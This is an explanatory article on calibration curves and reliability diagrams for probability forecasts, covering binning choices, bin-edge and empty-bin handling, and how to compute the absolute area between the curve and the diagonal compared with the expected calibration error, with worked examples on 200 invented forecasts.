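# Calibration curves for event probabilities and the absolute area between curve and diagonal

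## Predicted probabilities, outcomes and what calibration means

A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probability that a forecaster, human or machine, gave them beforehand. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events with a forecast of 10% happen 10% of the time, events with a forecast of 60% happen 60% of the time, and so on for every probability. The curve is then a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Real curves deviate from the diagonal, and the absolute area between curve and diagonal measures by how much. It adds up the vertical distance between the two over the whole probability scale, and distances above and below the diagonal both count as positive. Meteorologists, doctors, psychologists and machine-learning researchers draw such curves. A plot of the estimated curve together with the diagonal is called a reliability diagram.

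### Forecasts and outcomes

A calibration curve is computed from a list of pairs, each made up of a forecast p, which is a number between 0 and 1, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used this coding for ten rain forecasts, with a 1 for the three occasions when it rained and a 0 for the other seven. The event can be anything that someone can later confirm did or did not happen, such as a tumour turning out to be malignant or the price of a commodity rising.

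A single forecast and its outcome show almost nothing about calibration. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance also gives dry weather a 30% chance, so a dry day contradicts neither number. One outcome can contradict only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1. A large group of forecasts can provide much stronger evidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the psychological research, describes a hypothetical judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 turn out to be true. If 0.7 were right, about 7,000 should be true, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 46, so chance could not plausibly explain the result. This reasoning depends on the statements being independent, since 10,000 forecasts that all depend on the outcome of one election provide little more evidence than one forecast.

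This check does not require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), doubted that such a quantity has a practical meaning. Defining it would require a set of days identical in every relevant respect, and forecasters would probably disagree about which days belong in the set. Calibration avoids this problem by grouping days by their forecast probability. All the days with a forecast near 30% go into one group, however different their weather, and the test is whether it rained on about 30% of them.

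### The calibration curve and the diagonal

In symbols, the calibration curve is the function

c(p) = P(y = 1 | forecast = p),

the probability that the event happens given that the forecast was p. A forecaster is calibrated if c(p) = p. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the same condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the probability that a model f computes from the information X. The two versions agree because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

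DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a forecaster by two functions. One is c(p), in different notation, and the other records how often the forecaster uses each value p. They require c(p) = p only at the values the forecaster uses, and a user can then take the forecasts at face value. If a forecaster never says 35%, c(0.35) is undefined. Computing the area over the whole scale from 0 to 1 still requires a curve there, so whoever computes it has to fill in the missing stretch.

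The term "calibration curve" refers both to the function c(p), which describes how often the event would occur at each predicted probability p over an unlimited run of forecasts, and to an estimate of that function from limited data, such as a few hundred forecasts. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so that c(p) lies exactly on the diagonal, the estimate varies around it.

On a reliability diagram the forecast runs along the horizontal axis and the event frequency up the vertical one. A point above the diagonal means that the events happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the forecasts were too low. A point below the diagonal means that they were too high. Brier's paper has an early example, in which 85 rain forecasts fall into five ranges:

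| Forecast probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

In each of the four upper ranges, the frequency is lower than the lowest forecast in the range, so these four points lie below the diagonal wherever in the range the forecasts fell. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier noted that frequencies rose with the forecasts but that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale. With 17 forecasts per range on average, one more or one fewer wet day changes a frequency by about 0.06, which is small compared with the larger discrepancies in the table.

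### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose that someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to many statements. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the person overconfident if only 70% of them are true, and underconfident if 95% are true. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence only on the right-hand side of the diagram. For example, a forecast of 0.2 for rain is also a forecast of 0.8 for dry weather. If it rains on only 10% of the days with this forecast, the point lies below the diagonal, but the forecaster was underconfident, because 90% of those days were dry.

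An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too extreme, so the calibration curve is flatter than the diagonal. It lies above the diagonal at low forecasts and crosses below it at high ones. For example, if the stated odds are always the square of the real odds, a forecast of 0.9 means stated odds of 9 to 1 and real odds of 3 to 1, which is a frequency of 0.75. Events forecast at 0.1 happen with a frequency of 0.25, and those forecast at 0.5 happen half the time. If the real odds are instead the square of the stated odds, the forecaster is underconfident. The curve is then steeper than the diagonal, and passes through 0.1 at a forecast of 0.25 and through 0.9 at a forecast of 0.75.

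The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a software package for checking medical risk models, labels the two shapes "overfitted" and "underfitted". A model fitted too closely to its training data typically produces predictions that are too extreme, but the same shape can have other causes. For example, Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed a 1962 study by Root in which weather forecasters' 4,138 forecasts of rain and snow were too low at the low end and too high at the high end.

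Some curves fit neither description. In 1951 Williams asked eight forecasters in Salt Lake City to attach probabilities to their precipitation forecasts, and the 1,095 probabilities they gave were too high over most of the scale. This is a bias towards predicting the event rather than overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because people more readily forgive a forecast that makes them carry an umbrella for nothing than one that leaves them wet. Brier's 85 forecasts have the same pattern.

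### Few distinct values or many

Williams's forecasters could only give a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With so few values, we can estimate the curve by counting. The estimate of c(0.6) is the fraction of 0.6 forecasts that were followed by rain. DeGroot and Fienberg assume a finite set of permitted forecasts throughout.

Statistical models produce forecasts such as 0.7134 and 0.7208, and the values in a data set are typically all different, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. Each value then has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Plotting these frequencies against the forecasts gives a scatter of points along the top and bottom edges of the diagram, far from the diagonal even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. For calibrated forecasts near 0.7, for instance, 70% of the points lie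 0.3 above the diagonal and 30% lie 0.7 below it, an average distance of 0.42.

Many practical forecasts fall between these two cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues examine 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, from a European system that runs 52 versions of a weather forecast side by side. Each probability is a multiple of 1/52, which gives 53 possible values for 86 forecasts. The values are technically discrete, but there are too few forecasts to tally outcomes separately at each one. The software that accompanies their paper treats forecasts as discrete if no two distinct values are closer together than 0.01. This is a sensible default for choosing a style of plot, but it doesn't guarantee enough data at each value. For example, 200 forecasts in whole percentages would pass the test but could be spread over 101 values.

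The remedy is to pool forecasts that are close together, by binning or smoothing. Pooling assumes that c(p) does not change abruptly between neighbouring values of p, and no amount of data removes the need for this assumption. Suppose that all the forecasts are very close to 0.5 and no two are equal. If every event is a fair coin toss, the forecasts are calibrated. Now suppose instead that each forecast value has a fixed outcome. The event always happens at 0.500013 and never at 0.500014, for example, and it happens at half of the values, in no particular order. Then c(p) is always 0 or 1, about 0.5 away from the diagonal. A sample in which no forecast value repeats looks the same in both cases.

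Chatterjee and Barber state the general result for the average squared distance between c(p) and p. If a model's forecasts can take any value in some interval around q, then for every method of estimating that distance, whatever the sample size, there are data on which the method's expected answer is wrong by q(1 − q)/2 or an amount arbitrarily close to it. At q = 0.5 the bound is 0.125, halfway between the true values in the two worlds, 0 and 0.25. Most people would readily rule out the second world as far-fetched, but it is less clear how smooth the curve is at the scale of a bin one tenth wide.

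### Forecasts of an event and confidence in an answer

So far p has been the probability of an event fixed in advance, such as rain. In much of the machine-learning literature, the event is instead that a classifier's answer is correct. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and it typically gives each class a probability. Researchers take the class with the highest probability as the classifier's answer, and that probability as its confidence. All the definitions above carry over, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that answers ten times with confidence 0.7. It is calibrated at that level if seven answers are right and miscalibrated if only four are. Ten answers are weak evidence of miscalibration, however, since a calibrated classifier would get four or fewer right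 about one time in twenty.

The same output can yield different pairs of probability and outcome. One of Pavlovic's images shows a dog, but the model assigns probabilities of 0.92 to toad, 0.04 to dog and 0.04 to cat. The pair is (0.92, 0) for the model's confidence in its top answer, and (0.04, 1) for its forecast of the event "the picture is of a dog".

In earlier work in psychology, Lichtenstein and colleagues separate "full-range" tasks, in which people give the probability of a stated alternative, from "half-range" tasks, in which they choose the likelier of two answers and then rate their confidence in it. Confidence in the likeliest of k answers cannot fall below 1/k, or 0.5 when there are two, so the part of the diagram below that value stays empty. Good calibration of confidence also does not show that the event forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability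 of rain on half of all days and 0.8 on the other half, and it rains on 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. Both forecasts are too high by 0.1. When they are converted to confidence in the likelier answer, the first group has 0.8 confidence in "dry", which is right 90% of the time, and the second has 0.8 confidence in "rain", which is right 70% of the time. Across all days, confidence is 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right, so the miscalibration no longer shows.

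### Origins

The study of calibration began in weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, graded 1,951 predictions by how sure he was of them. Those he graded "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8% and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. The grades were not probabilities, so these frequencies could not be compared with a diagonal. *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) revised meteorologists' long-held view that Cooke's work was the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts. Brier's 1950 paper compared numerical forecasts with observed frequencies and introduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome.

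Large datasets became available after 1965, when the US weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide, as the review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) recounts. For the year from April 1967, Lichtenstein and colleagues report calibration curves each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The mean absolute error was only 0.03 for forecasts of the period immediately ahead. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes of this kind that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Statisticians then developed the theory, in Dawid's 1982 paper and DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on comparing forecasters.

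Machine learning researchers began studying calibration in earnest in the 2010s. Pavlovic traces the field's usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), to papers by Naeini and colleagues in 2015 and Guo and colleagues in 2017. The 2017 paper became well known for finding that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. The ECE usually sorts forecasts into bins of equal width, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Two psychologists, Adams and Adams, had used the same formula, apart from the bins, in 1961 as a "mean absolute discrepancy score". Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in 1976 that almost nobody had cited the Adamses' work, and that nothing was known about how such measures behave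 in samples of limited size.

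## Building the curve from binned predictions

When forecasts take too many distinct values to count outcomes at each one, the usual way to estimate the calibration curve is to cut the probability scale into intervals, called bins, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the bin edges, for example at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
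2. Put each forecast, together with its outcome, into the bin that contains it.
3. In each bin, count the forecasts, average them, and divide the number of events by the number of forecasts.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical one.
5. Draw the diagonal.
6. Add a histogram of the forecasts, usually underneath.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, define the averages of the third step formally. If bin k holds n_k forecasts p_i with outcomes y_i, then

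mean forecast = (1/n_k) Σ p_i,  event frequency = (1/n_k) Σ y_i.

The gap is the event frequency minus the mean forecast, so it is positive when the forecasts were too low. Multiplying the gap by n_k gives the number of events that happened minus the number expected from the forecasts.

It is best to fix the bin edges before looking at the outcomes. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the choice of bins fairly arbitrary and warn that it lets an analyst fudge the results, on purpose or by accident.

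### 200 forecasts in ten bins

Suppose that a forecaster makes 200 forecasts and uses only the values 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The numbers below are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Ten bins of equal width give this table:

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Events | Event frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 60 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 40 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
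| 0.2–0.3 | 20 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 10 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

Overall the forecasts implied 69 events and 67 happened, so they were about right on average. But events happened more often than forecast when the probability was below 0.5 (25 events against 22 expected) and less often when it was above 0.5 (42 against 47), which is the pattern of mild overconfidence.

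The event frequency falls from 0.50 to 0.40 between the fifth and sixth bins, and from 0.70 to 0.60 between the seventh and eighth. Each drop amounts to a single event, because one event in a bin of ten forecasts changes the frequency by 0.1.

In this data set, each bin contains only one forecast value, the bin's midpoint, so no forecast lies on an edge. With real forecasts, an analyst usually has to make several small decisions that don't arise here.

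### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the probability scale into intervals of the same length, as in the table. Equal-mass bins divide the sorted forecasts into groups of about the same size. Their edges depend on the forecasts, but still not on the outcomes. The *calibration_curve* function in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, offers both kinds and uses five equal-width bins by default. There is no agreed number of bins, but Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) report in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20. *Calibrate* (2022) shows that both the number and the kind of bins can drastically change how the diagram looks.

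Equal-width bins are easy to describe and to compare across data sets, but they often fill unevenly. In the table, the counts range from 10 to 60. The imbalance can be far greater for a program that estimates the probability that each pixel in an image belongs to some object. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses equal-mass bins for this task because overconfident programs give most pixels a probability close to 0 or 1.

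Equal-mass bins can be only approximately equal when many forecasts share a value. Four bins for the 200 forecasts should hold 50 each, but 60 forecasts are exactly 0.05 and belong in the same bin. The nearest arrangement has 60 forecasts at 0.05, 40 at 0.15, 50 from 0.25 to 0.55 and 50 from 0.65 to 0.95. Equal-mass bins also become wide where forecasts are sparse. In the last bin, a single point represents forecasts as different as 0.65 and 0.95.

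Some forecasters combine the two kinds of bin. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts from 101 narrow bins and merges neighbours until the counts are roughly equal, but caps the width of each merged bin at 0.1. Most of its probabilities are close to zero, so equal counts alone would have put the whole upper range in one broad bin. Bins can also match the categories that users receive. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, mention a European seasonal forecasting system that issued probabilities in seven categories of unequal width, among them 0.2–0.4 and 0.7–1.0.

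### Mean forecast or midpoint

Dimitriadis and colleagues note that researchers plot the event frequency in each bin against either the bin's midpoint or its mean forecast. The mean is the better choice. If every forecast in a bin is correct, the expected number of events is the sum of the forecasts, so the expected frequency is their mean, however they are spread within the bin. The midpoint equals the expected frequency only if it happens to equal that mean.

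Suppose that the bin from 0 to 0.1 holds 80 forecasts of 0.01 and 20 forecasts of 0.06. The expected number of events is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and 2 events happen. The mean forecast and the event frequency are both 0.02, so a point plotted at the mean forecast lies on the diagonal. Plotting the point at the bin's midpoint, 0.05, would put it 0.03 below the diagonal and wrongly make the forecasts look 2.5 times as high as the event frequency.

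Plotting each bin at its midpoint instead of its mean forecast can hide miscalibration. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives an example with two bins that meet at 0.5. One event follows four forecasts of 0, and three events follow four forecasts of 1, so the mean forecast and the event frequency differ by 0.25 in each bin. Plotted at the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, both points lie exactly on the diagonal. A midpoint can differ from the bin's mean forecast by up to half the bin's width, which is 0.05 with ten equal-width bins and much more in a wide equal-mass bin.

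Bin midpoints were standard in early diagrams and are still used as labels. NOAA, the US weather agency, has a web tool called *Probability Verification* that labels its bins by the midpoints 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. This is harmless if the forecasts are spread evenly through each bin.

Even when a bin is plotted at its mean forecast, its expected frequency differs slightly from the height of the true curve there if the curve bends within the bin. For instance, if the true curve is c(p) = p² and a bin holds equal numbers of forecasts at 0.6 and 0.8, the expected frequency is (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.50, while the curve's height at 0.7 is 0.49.

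### Forecasts on a bin edge

Papers differ on whether a forecast of exactly 0.3 goes into the bin below or the bin above. Kängsepp and colleagues include the lower edge of each bin, so 0.3 belongs to the bin from 0.3 to 0.4. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which follows the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, includes the upper edge, so 0.3 belongs to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3.

Each rule needs an exception at one end of the scale. A forecast of 1 has no bin if bins include only their lower edge, unless the last bin includes both edges, and a forecast of 0 has no bin if they include only their upper edge. The formula in *Socrates Loss* has no exception for 0 and does not need one, because it is for a classifier's confidence in its top answer, which cannot be 0. The same formula applied to rain forecasts would leave out every forecast of 0%.

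The rule for values on a bin edge hardly matters when forecasts have many decimals, because few fall on an edge, but people and language models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the stated values were multiples of five, and LLaMA-4-Maverick gave 90 for more than a third of its answers. With ten equal-width bins, the answers at 90 share a bin with those at 95 and 100 if bins include their lower edge, and with those at 85 if bins include their upper edge.

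Bin edges can also separate weather forecasts whose difference has no practical meaning for the public. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the official thunderstorm probabilities had a ceiling of 29% or 30% on days when the outlook category was "possible". Each histogram bin includes its lower edge, so a 30% forecast counts in the bin from 30% to 40% and a 29% forecast counts in the bin below.

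The edge rule matters more when points are plotted at bin midpoints instead of mean forecasts. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and all forecasts are multiples of 0.1 and perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 0.3 have an event frequency of 0.3, so plotting them at their mean puts the point on the diagonal under either rule. Plotting them at the midpoint moves the point to 0.35 on the horizontal axis if bins include their lower edge, or to 0.25 if they include their upper edge, so the same forecasts look too high or too low by 0.05.

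A simple remedy for round-number forecasts is to centre the bins on the round numbers. The thunderstorm study uses 101 bins centred on 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and assigns each forecast to the nearest centre. For forecasts in tenths, the equivalent is eleven bins centred on 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, with the first and last half as wide as the others. Centring the bins this way also protects against floating-point rounding errors. For example, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a forecast of 0.3 can fall below a bin edge calculated as 3 × 0.1.

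### Empty bins

A bin without forecasts has no mean forecast or event frequency, because computing either would mean dividing by zero. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) therefore computes the averages only for bins with at least one forecast, and *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) excludes empty bins. scikit-learn drops them too. A user who asks for ten bins may get back only seven points, and pairing them with the first seven bin edges would put them in the wrong places.

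Empty bins are common. When Pavlovic sorts nine confidence values into ten bins instead of five, half of the bins are empty. More data does not always fill them. The models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 permitted values, and the three most frequent values made up at least 78% of each model's answers. As a result, most equal-width bins were empty or nearly so, even with more than 3,000 questions per model.

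A bin with no forecasts should be left out of the plot. Entering a frequency of 0 would put a point on the bottom edge of the diagram, as if events with those forecasts never happened, and entering the bin's midpoint would put it on the diagonal, as if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The absolute area covers the whole probability scale, however, so computing it requires a decision about how to treat the gap.

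### Dots, joined lines or bars

Each dot shows the pair of averages measured in one bin. Lines between the dots make the curve's shape easier to see, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, prefers them to bars for this reason. But the lines also fill in values that nobody measured. In the 200 forecasts, the line from (0.25, 0.35) to (0.35, 0.30) crosses the diagonal at about 0.32, although the forecaster never gave a probability between 0.25 and 0.35. A line drawn across several empty bins in a row can suggest good or bad calibration over a wide range with no forecasts, so it is safer to keep the dots visible and break the line there.

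According to Lane, bars are slightly more common than lines in machine learning. A bar covers the width of the bin and is as high as the event frequency. The gap is hard to see because the top of the bar is flat while the diagonal rises by the width of the bin. For example, if the event frequency is 0.35 in the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, the top of the bar is 0.15 above the diagonal at the left corner and 0.05 above it at the right corner, while the gap is 0.10.

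The bar's height also does not depend on the mean forecast. Kängsepp and colleagues describe a bin from 0 to 0.1 with an event frequency of 0.08 and a mean forecast of 0.02. The gap between the two is 0.06, but a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts in that bin averaged 0.08 would have an identical bar. Many diagrams add a second, red bar for the gap, which shows it correctly only if drawn at the mean forecast rather than at the centre of the bin.

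Their own solution is to tilt the top of each bar to match the slope of the diagonal and run it through the point given by the two averages. In this example, the top rises from 0.06 at the left edge to 0.16 at the right edge and stays 0.06 above the diagonal throughout, so the reader can see the gap anywhere in the bin. The tilted top assumes that every forecast in the bin is wrong by the same amount, whereas a flat top assumes that every event in the bin is equally likely.

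### Why the histogram belongs on the plot

The points do not show how many forecasts each one represents. In the example, the point at 0.05 represents 60 forecasts and the point at 0.55 represents 10, yet they look the same. One more event would raise the first point by less than 0.02 and the second point by 0.1. Half of the forecasts are in the first two bins, which take up a fifth of the horizontal axis.

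Wilks, in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, gives a more general reason. The record of forecasts and outcomes factors into two parts:

P(forecast and outcome) = P(outcome | forecast) × P(forecast).

The points show the event frequency in each bin and the histogram shows the share of forecasts in each bin, so together they give the full joint distribution of binned forecasts and outcomes. A reader can use them to rebuild the table. For example, the lowest bin holds 30% of the 200 forecasts and has an event frequency of 0.10, so it contains 200 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 6 events. This works only if the histogram uses the same bins as the points.

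The histogram also shows how far the forecasts depart from the overall event frequency, a property that meteorologists call sharpness. When forecasts have little sharpness, the histogram peaks near that frequency, according to the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*. In the example the overall frequency is 67/200, or 0.335, but the tallest bar is at 0.05 and a smaller peak is at 0.95, so the forecasts are fairly sharp. If the forecaster had said 0.335 every time, the diagram would have a single point exactly on the diagonal, and the histogram would have a single bar.

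Some authors instead show the counts by printing the number of forecasts next to each point, and others by drawing larger dots for larger counts. Wilks makes the area of each dot proportional to the count and omits dots that represent fewer than 20 forecasts. Under that rule, only four of the ten points in the example would remain. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* draws separate histograms for right and wrong answers, which show how well confidence separates the two. When most forecasts are close to zero, a logarithmic scale for the counts keeps the small bars visible.

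### What a reader can and cannot see

A diagram with a histogram shows which forecast probabilities were too high or too low, and by roughly how much. The Met Office suggests using it to make approximate corrections to forecasts. In its example, the event happens about 55% of the time when the forecast is 65%, so a user could treat a 65% forecast as about 55%.

The diagram does not show whether a gap between the curve and the diagonal is due to miscalibration or chance. In the example, 6 of the 10 events forecast at 0.75 happened. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 6 or fewer would still happen more than one time in five, so it would be rash to lower all future forecasts of 0.75 to 0.60. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, point out that the graph is hard to judge by eye because the spread of the forecasts and the binning vary from one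 diagram to the next. They recommend adding bars that show how much the frequencies would vary by chance.

The curve also hides errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds ten forecasts of 0.62, eight of which were followed by the event, and ten forecasts of 0.68, five of which were. The mean forecast and the event frequency are both 0.65, so the point is on the diagonal, although the event frequency minus the forecast is +0.18 in the first group and −0.18 in the second. Stephenson and colleagues describe binning as a crude form of smoothing that makes the curve less noisy but can introduce bias. They show that variation within bins also affects the Brier score, unless each bin contains a single forecast value.

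Even then, errors on different kinds of events can cancel out within a bin. Five of the ten events forecast at 0.45 happened. The diagram would look the same if those ten events were a football team's matches, and the team won all five at home and lost all five away. Lane describes a variant called the grouping diagram, which splits each bin into two groups of cases chosen to differ as much as possible in how often the answers were right. This requires information about the cases that a list of forecasts and outcomes does not contain.

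## Computing the absolute area and its variants

A reliability diagram shows where a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low, but often doesn't show which of two forecasters is better calibrated. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, explain that medical risk models are hard to rank by eye because readers are tempted to give every part of a calibration curve equal weight, although the worst part may concern very few patients. Comparison is even harder when the two curves appear in separate figures or papers. An older approach summarizes calibration by the intercept and slope of a line fitted to the log odds, but both can take their ideal values while the curve still deviates from the diagonal.

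The absolute area gives a single number for ranking classifiers. In *Calibrated simplex-mapping classification*, Heese, Schmid and colleagues (2021) drew a ten-bin curve for each of four classifiers, tested on about 19,000 cases, and computed the area between each curve and the diagonal. The area was 0.019 for their own method and 0.044, 0.058 and 0.062 for the other three. They give no margin of error, and the curves come from one data set, so the order of the last two could well change with another training sample.

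### The area and why the distance is absolute

The absolute area is

A = ∫₀¹ |c(p) − p| dp.

The probability scale has length 1, so the area is also the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. An area of 0.08 means that the curve is 8 percentage points away from the diagonal on average, with every part of the scale weighted equally.

Without the absolute value, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the calibration curve is c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, events forecast at 0.1 happen 30% of the time and events forecast at 0.9 happen 70% of the time, so the forecaster is overconfident. The difference c(p) − p is 0.25 − 0.5p, which falls from +0.25 at p = 0 through zero at p = 0.5 to −0.25 at p = 1. Its integral is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the same as for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The integral of |c(p) − p| is the total area of two triangles, each with a base of 0.5 and a height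 of 0.25, which is 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125.

The largest possible area is 0.75. At a forecast of p, the curve's distance from the diagonal is at most the larger of p and 1 − p, and integrating that limit from 0 to 1 gives 0.75. The area reaches this maximum only if every event forecast below 0.5 happens and no event forecast above 0.5 does. Forecasters rarely do this badly, so other reference points are more useful. If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and half of the events happen, the curve is flat at 0.5 and the area is 0.25. If the curve never falls as the forecast rises, the area is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the events always happen, or never happen, whatever the forecast.

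### The area from bins

On binned data the integral becomes a sum over the bins,

A ≈ Σ w_k |g_k|,

where w_k is the width of bin k and g_k is its gap. For the 200 forecasts, the ten absolute gaps add up to 0.80 and each bin is 0.1 wide, so the area is 0.080. The sum treats the gap as constant across each bin, which is the same assumption that Kängsepp and colleagues make when they tilt the tops of their bars.

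The signed sum for the same data is −0.030. It is negative because the gaps below the diagonal outweigh those above it, so the forecasts were somewhat too high when averaged over the scale. Gaps on opposite sides cancel, so the signed sum leaves out most of the miscalibration. It is best reported alongside the absolute area, never in place of it.

### Joining the dots gives a different answer

Joining the dots on the plotted curve with straight lines and measuring the area between those lines and the diagonal, as many people would, gives 0.050 on the 200 forecasts instead of 0.080. Part of the difference arises because the dots run only from 0.05 to 0.95, but most of it arises where the lines cross the diagonal.

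The first two dots show how. The gap is +0.05 at a forecast of 0.05 and −0.05 at 0.15, so the line between the dots crosses the diagonal halfway, at 0.10. It encloses two small triangles with a combined area of 0.0025. If the gap stayed at 0.05 in size all the way across, the area would be 0.0050, twice as much. In general, for a stretch of width w whose end gaps a and b have opposite signs, the exact area is

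w (a² + b²) / (2(|a| + |b|)).

When a and b have the same sign, the area is w(|a| + |b|)/2, which is the trapezoid rule. Seven of the nine lines in the example cross the diagonal.

A common shortcut is to take the absolute gaps first and then apply the trapezoid rule to them. This gives 0.073, which is not the area on the plot. The plotted line crosses the diagonal where the gap goes from +0.05 to −0.05, but the rule joins +0.05 to +0.05 and leaves out the crossing. Passing a list of absolute gaps to a standard integration routine gives the same number.

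The area also depends on whether and how the curve is extended from its end points to 0 and 1. Holding the first and last gaps constant raises the exact area from 0.050 to 0.057. Joining the end points to the corners of the diagram raises it to 0.053. The trapezoid rule on absolute gaps, with the end gaps also held constant, gives 0.080, which equals the bin sum.

All of these numbers are correct, but they are not interchangeable. If the true curve crossed the diagonal seven times, straight joins would follow it more closely. But each of the middle bins here holds only ten forecasts, so much of the zigzag may be chance. Joining the points partly cancels this chance variation, while the bin sum keeps it. However, anyone can reproduce the bin sum from the table without knowing how the author drew the lines. Below, 0.080 always refers to the bin sum.

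Empty bins require a choice about what gap to assign them. Suppose the ten forecasts of 0.75 had never been made. The remaining nine bins contribute 0.065, and using this total as the area assumes perfect calibration between 0.7 and 0.8. Dividing it by 0.9, the fraction of the scale that has forecasts, gives an average distance of 0.072 and assumes the empty bin has the average gap of the others. Giving the empty bin the same gap as its left-hand neighbour yields 0.070. The choice makes little difference with one empty bin, but a language model that uses only a few round numbers can leave most of the scale empty, and then the rule largely determines the result. In that case it is more honest to report the average over the occupied bins and state how much of the scale they cover.

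### Weighting by the forecasts actually made

The expected calibration error averages the same distances over the forecasts instead of over the scale:

ECE = ∫₀¹ |c(p) − p| f(p) dp,

where f(p) is the density of the forecasts, high where the forecaster gives many of them. The usual estimate is the binned ECE, which multiplies each absolute gap by the bin's share of the forecasts:

binned ECE = Σ (n_k / n) |g_k|.

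For the 200 forecasts the two calculations look like this:

| Bin | Absolute gap | Width × gap | Share of forecasts | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
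| 0.6–0.7 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.0700 |

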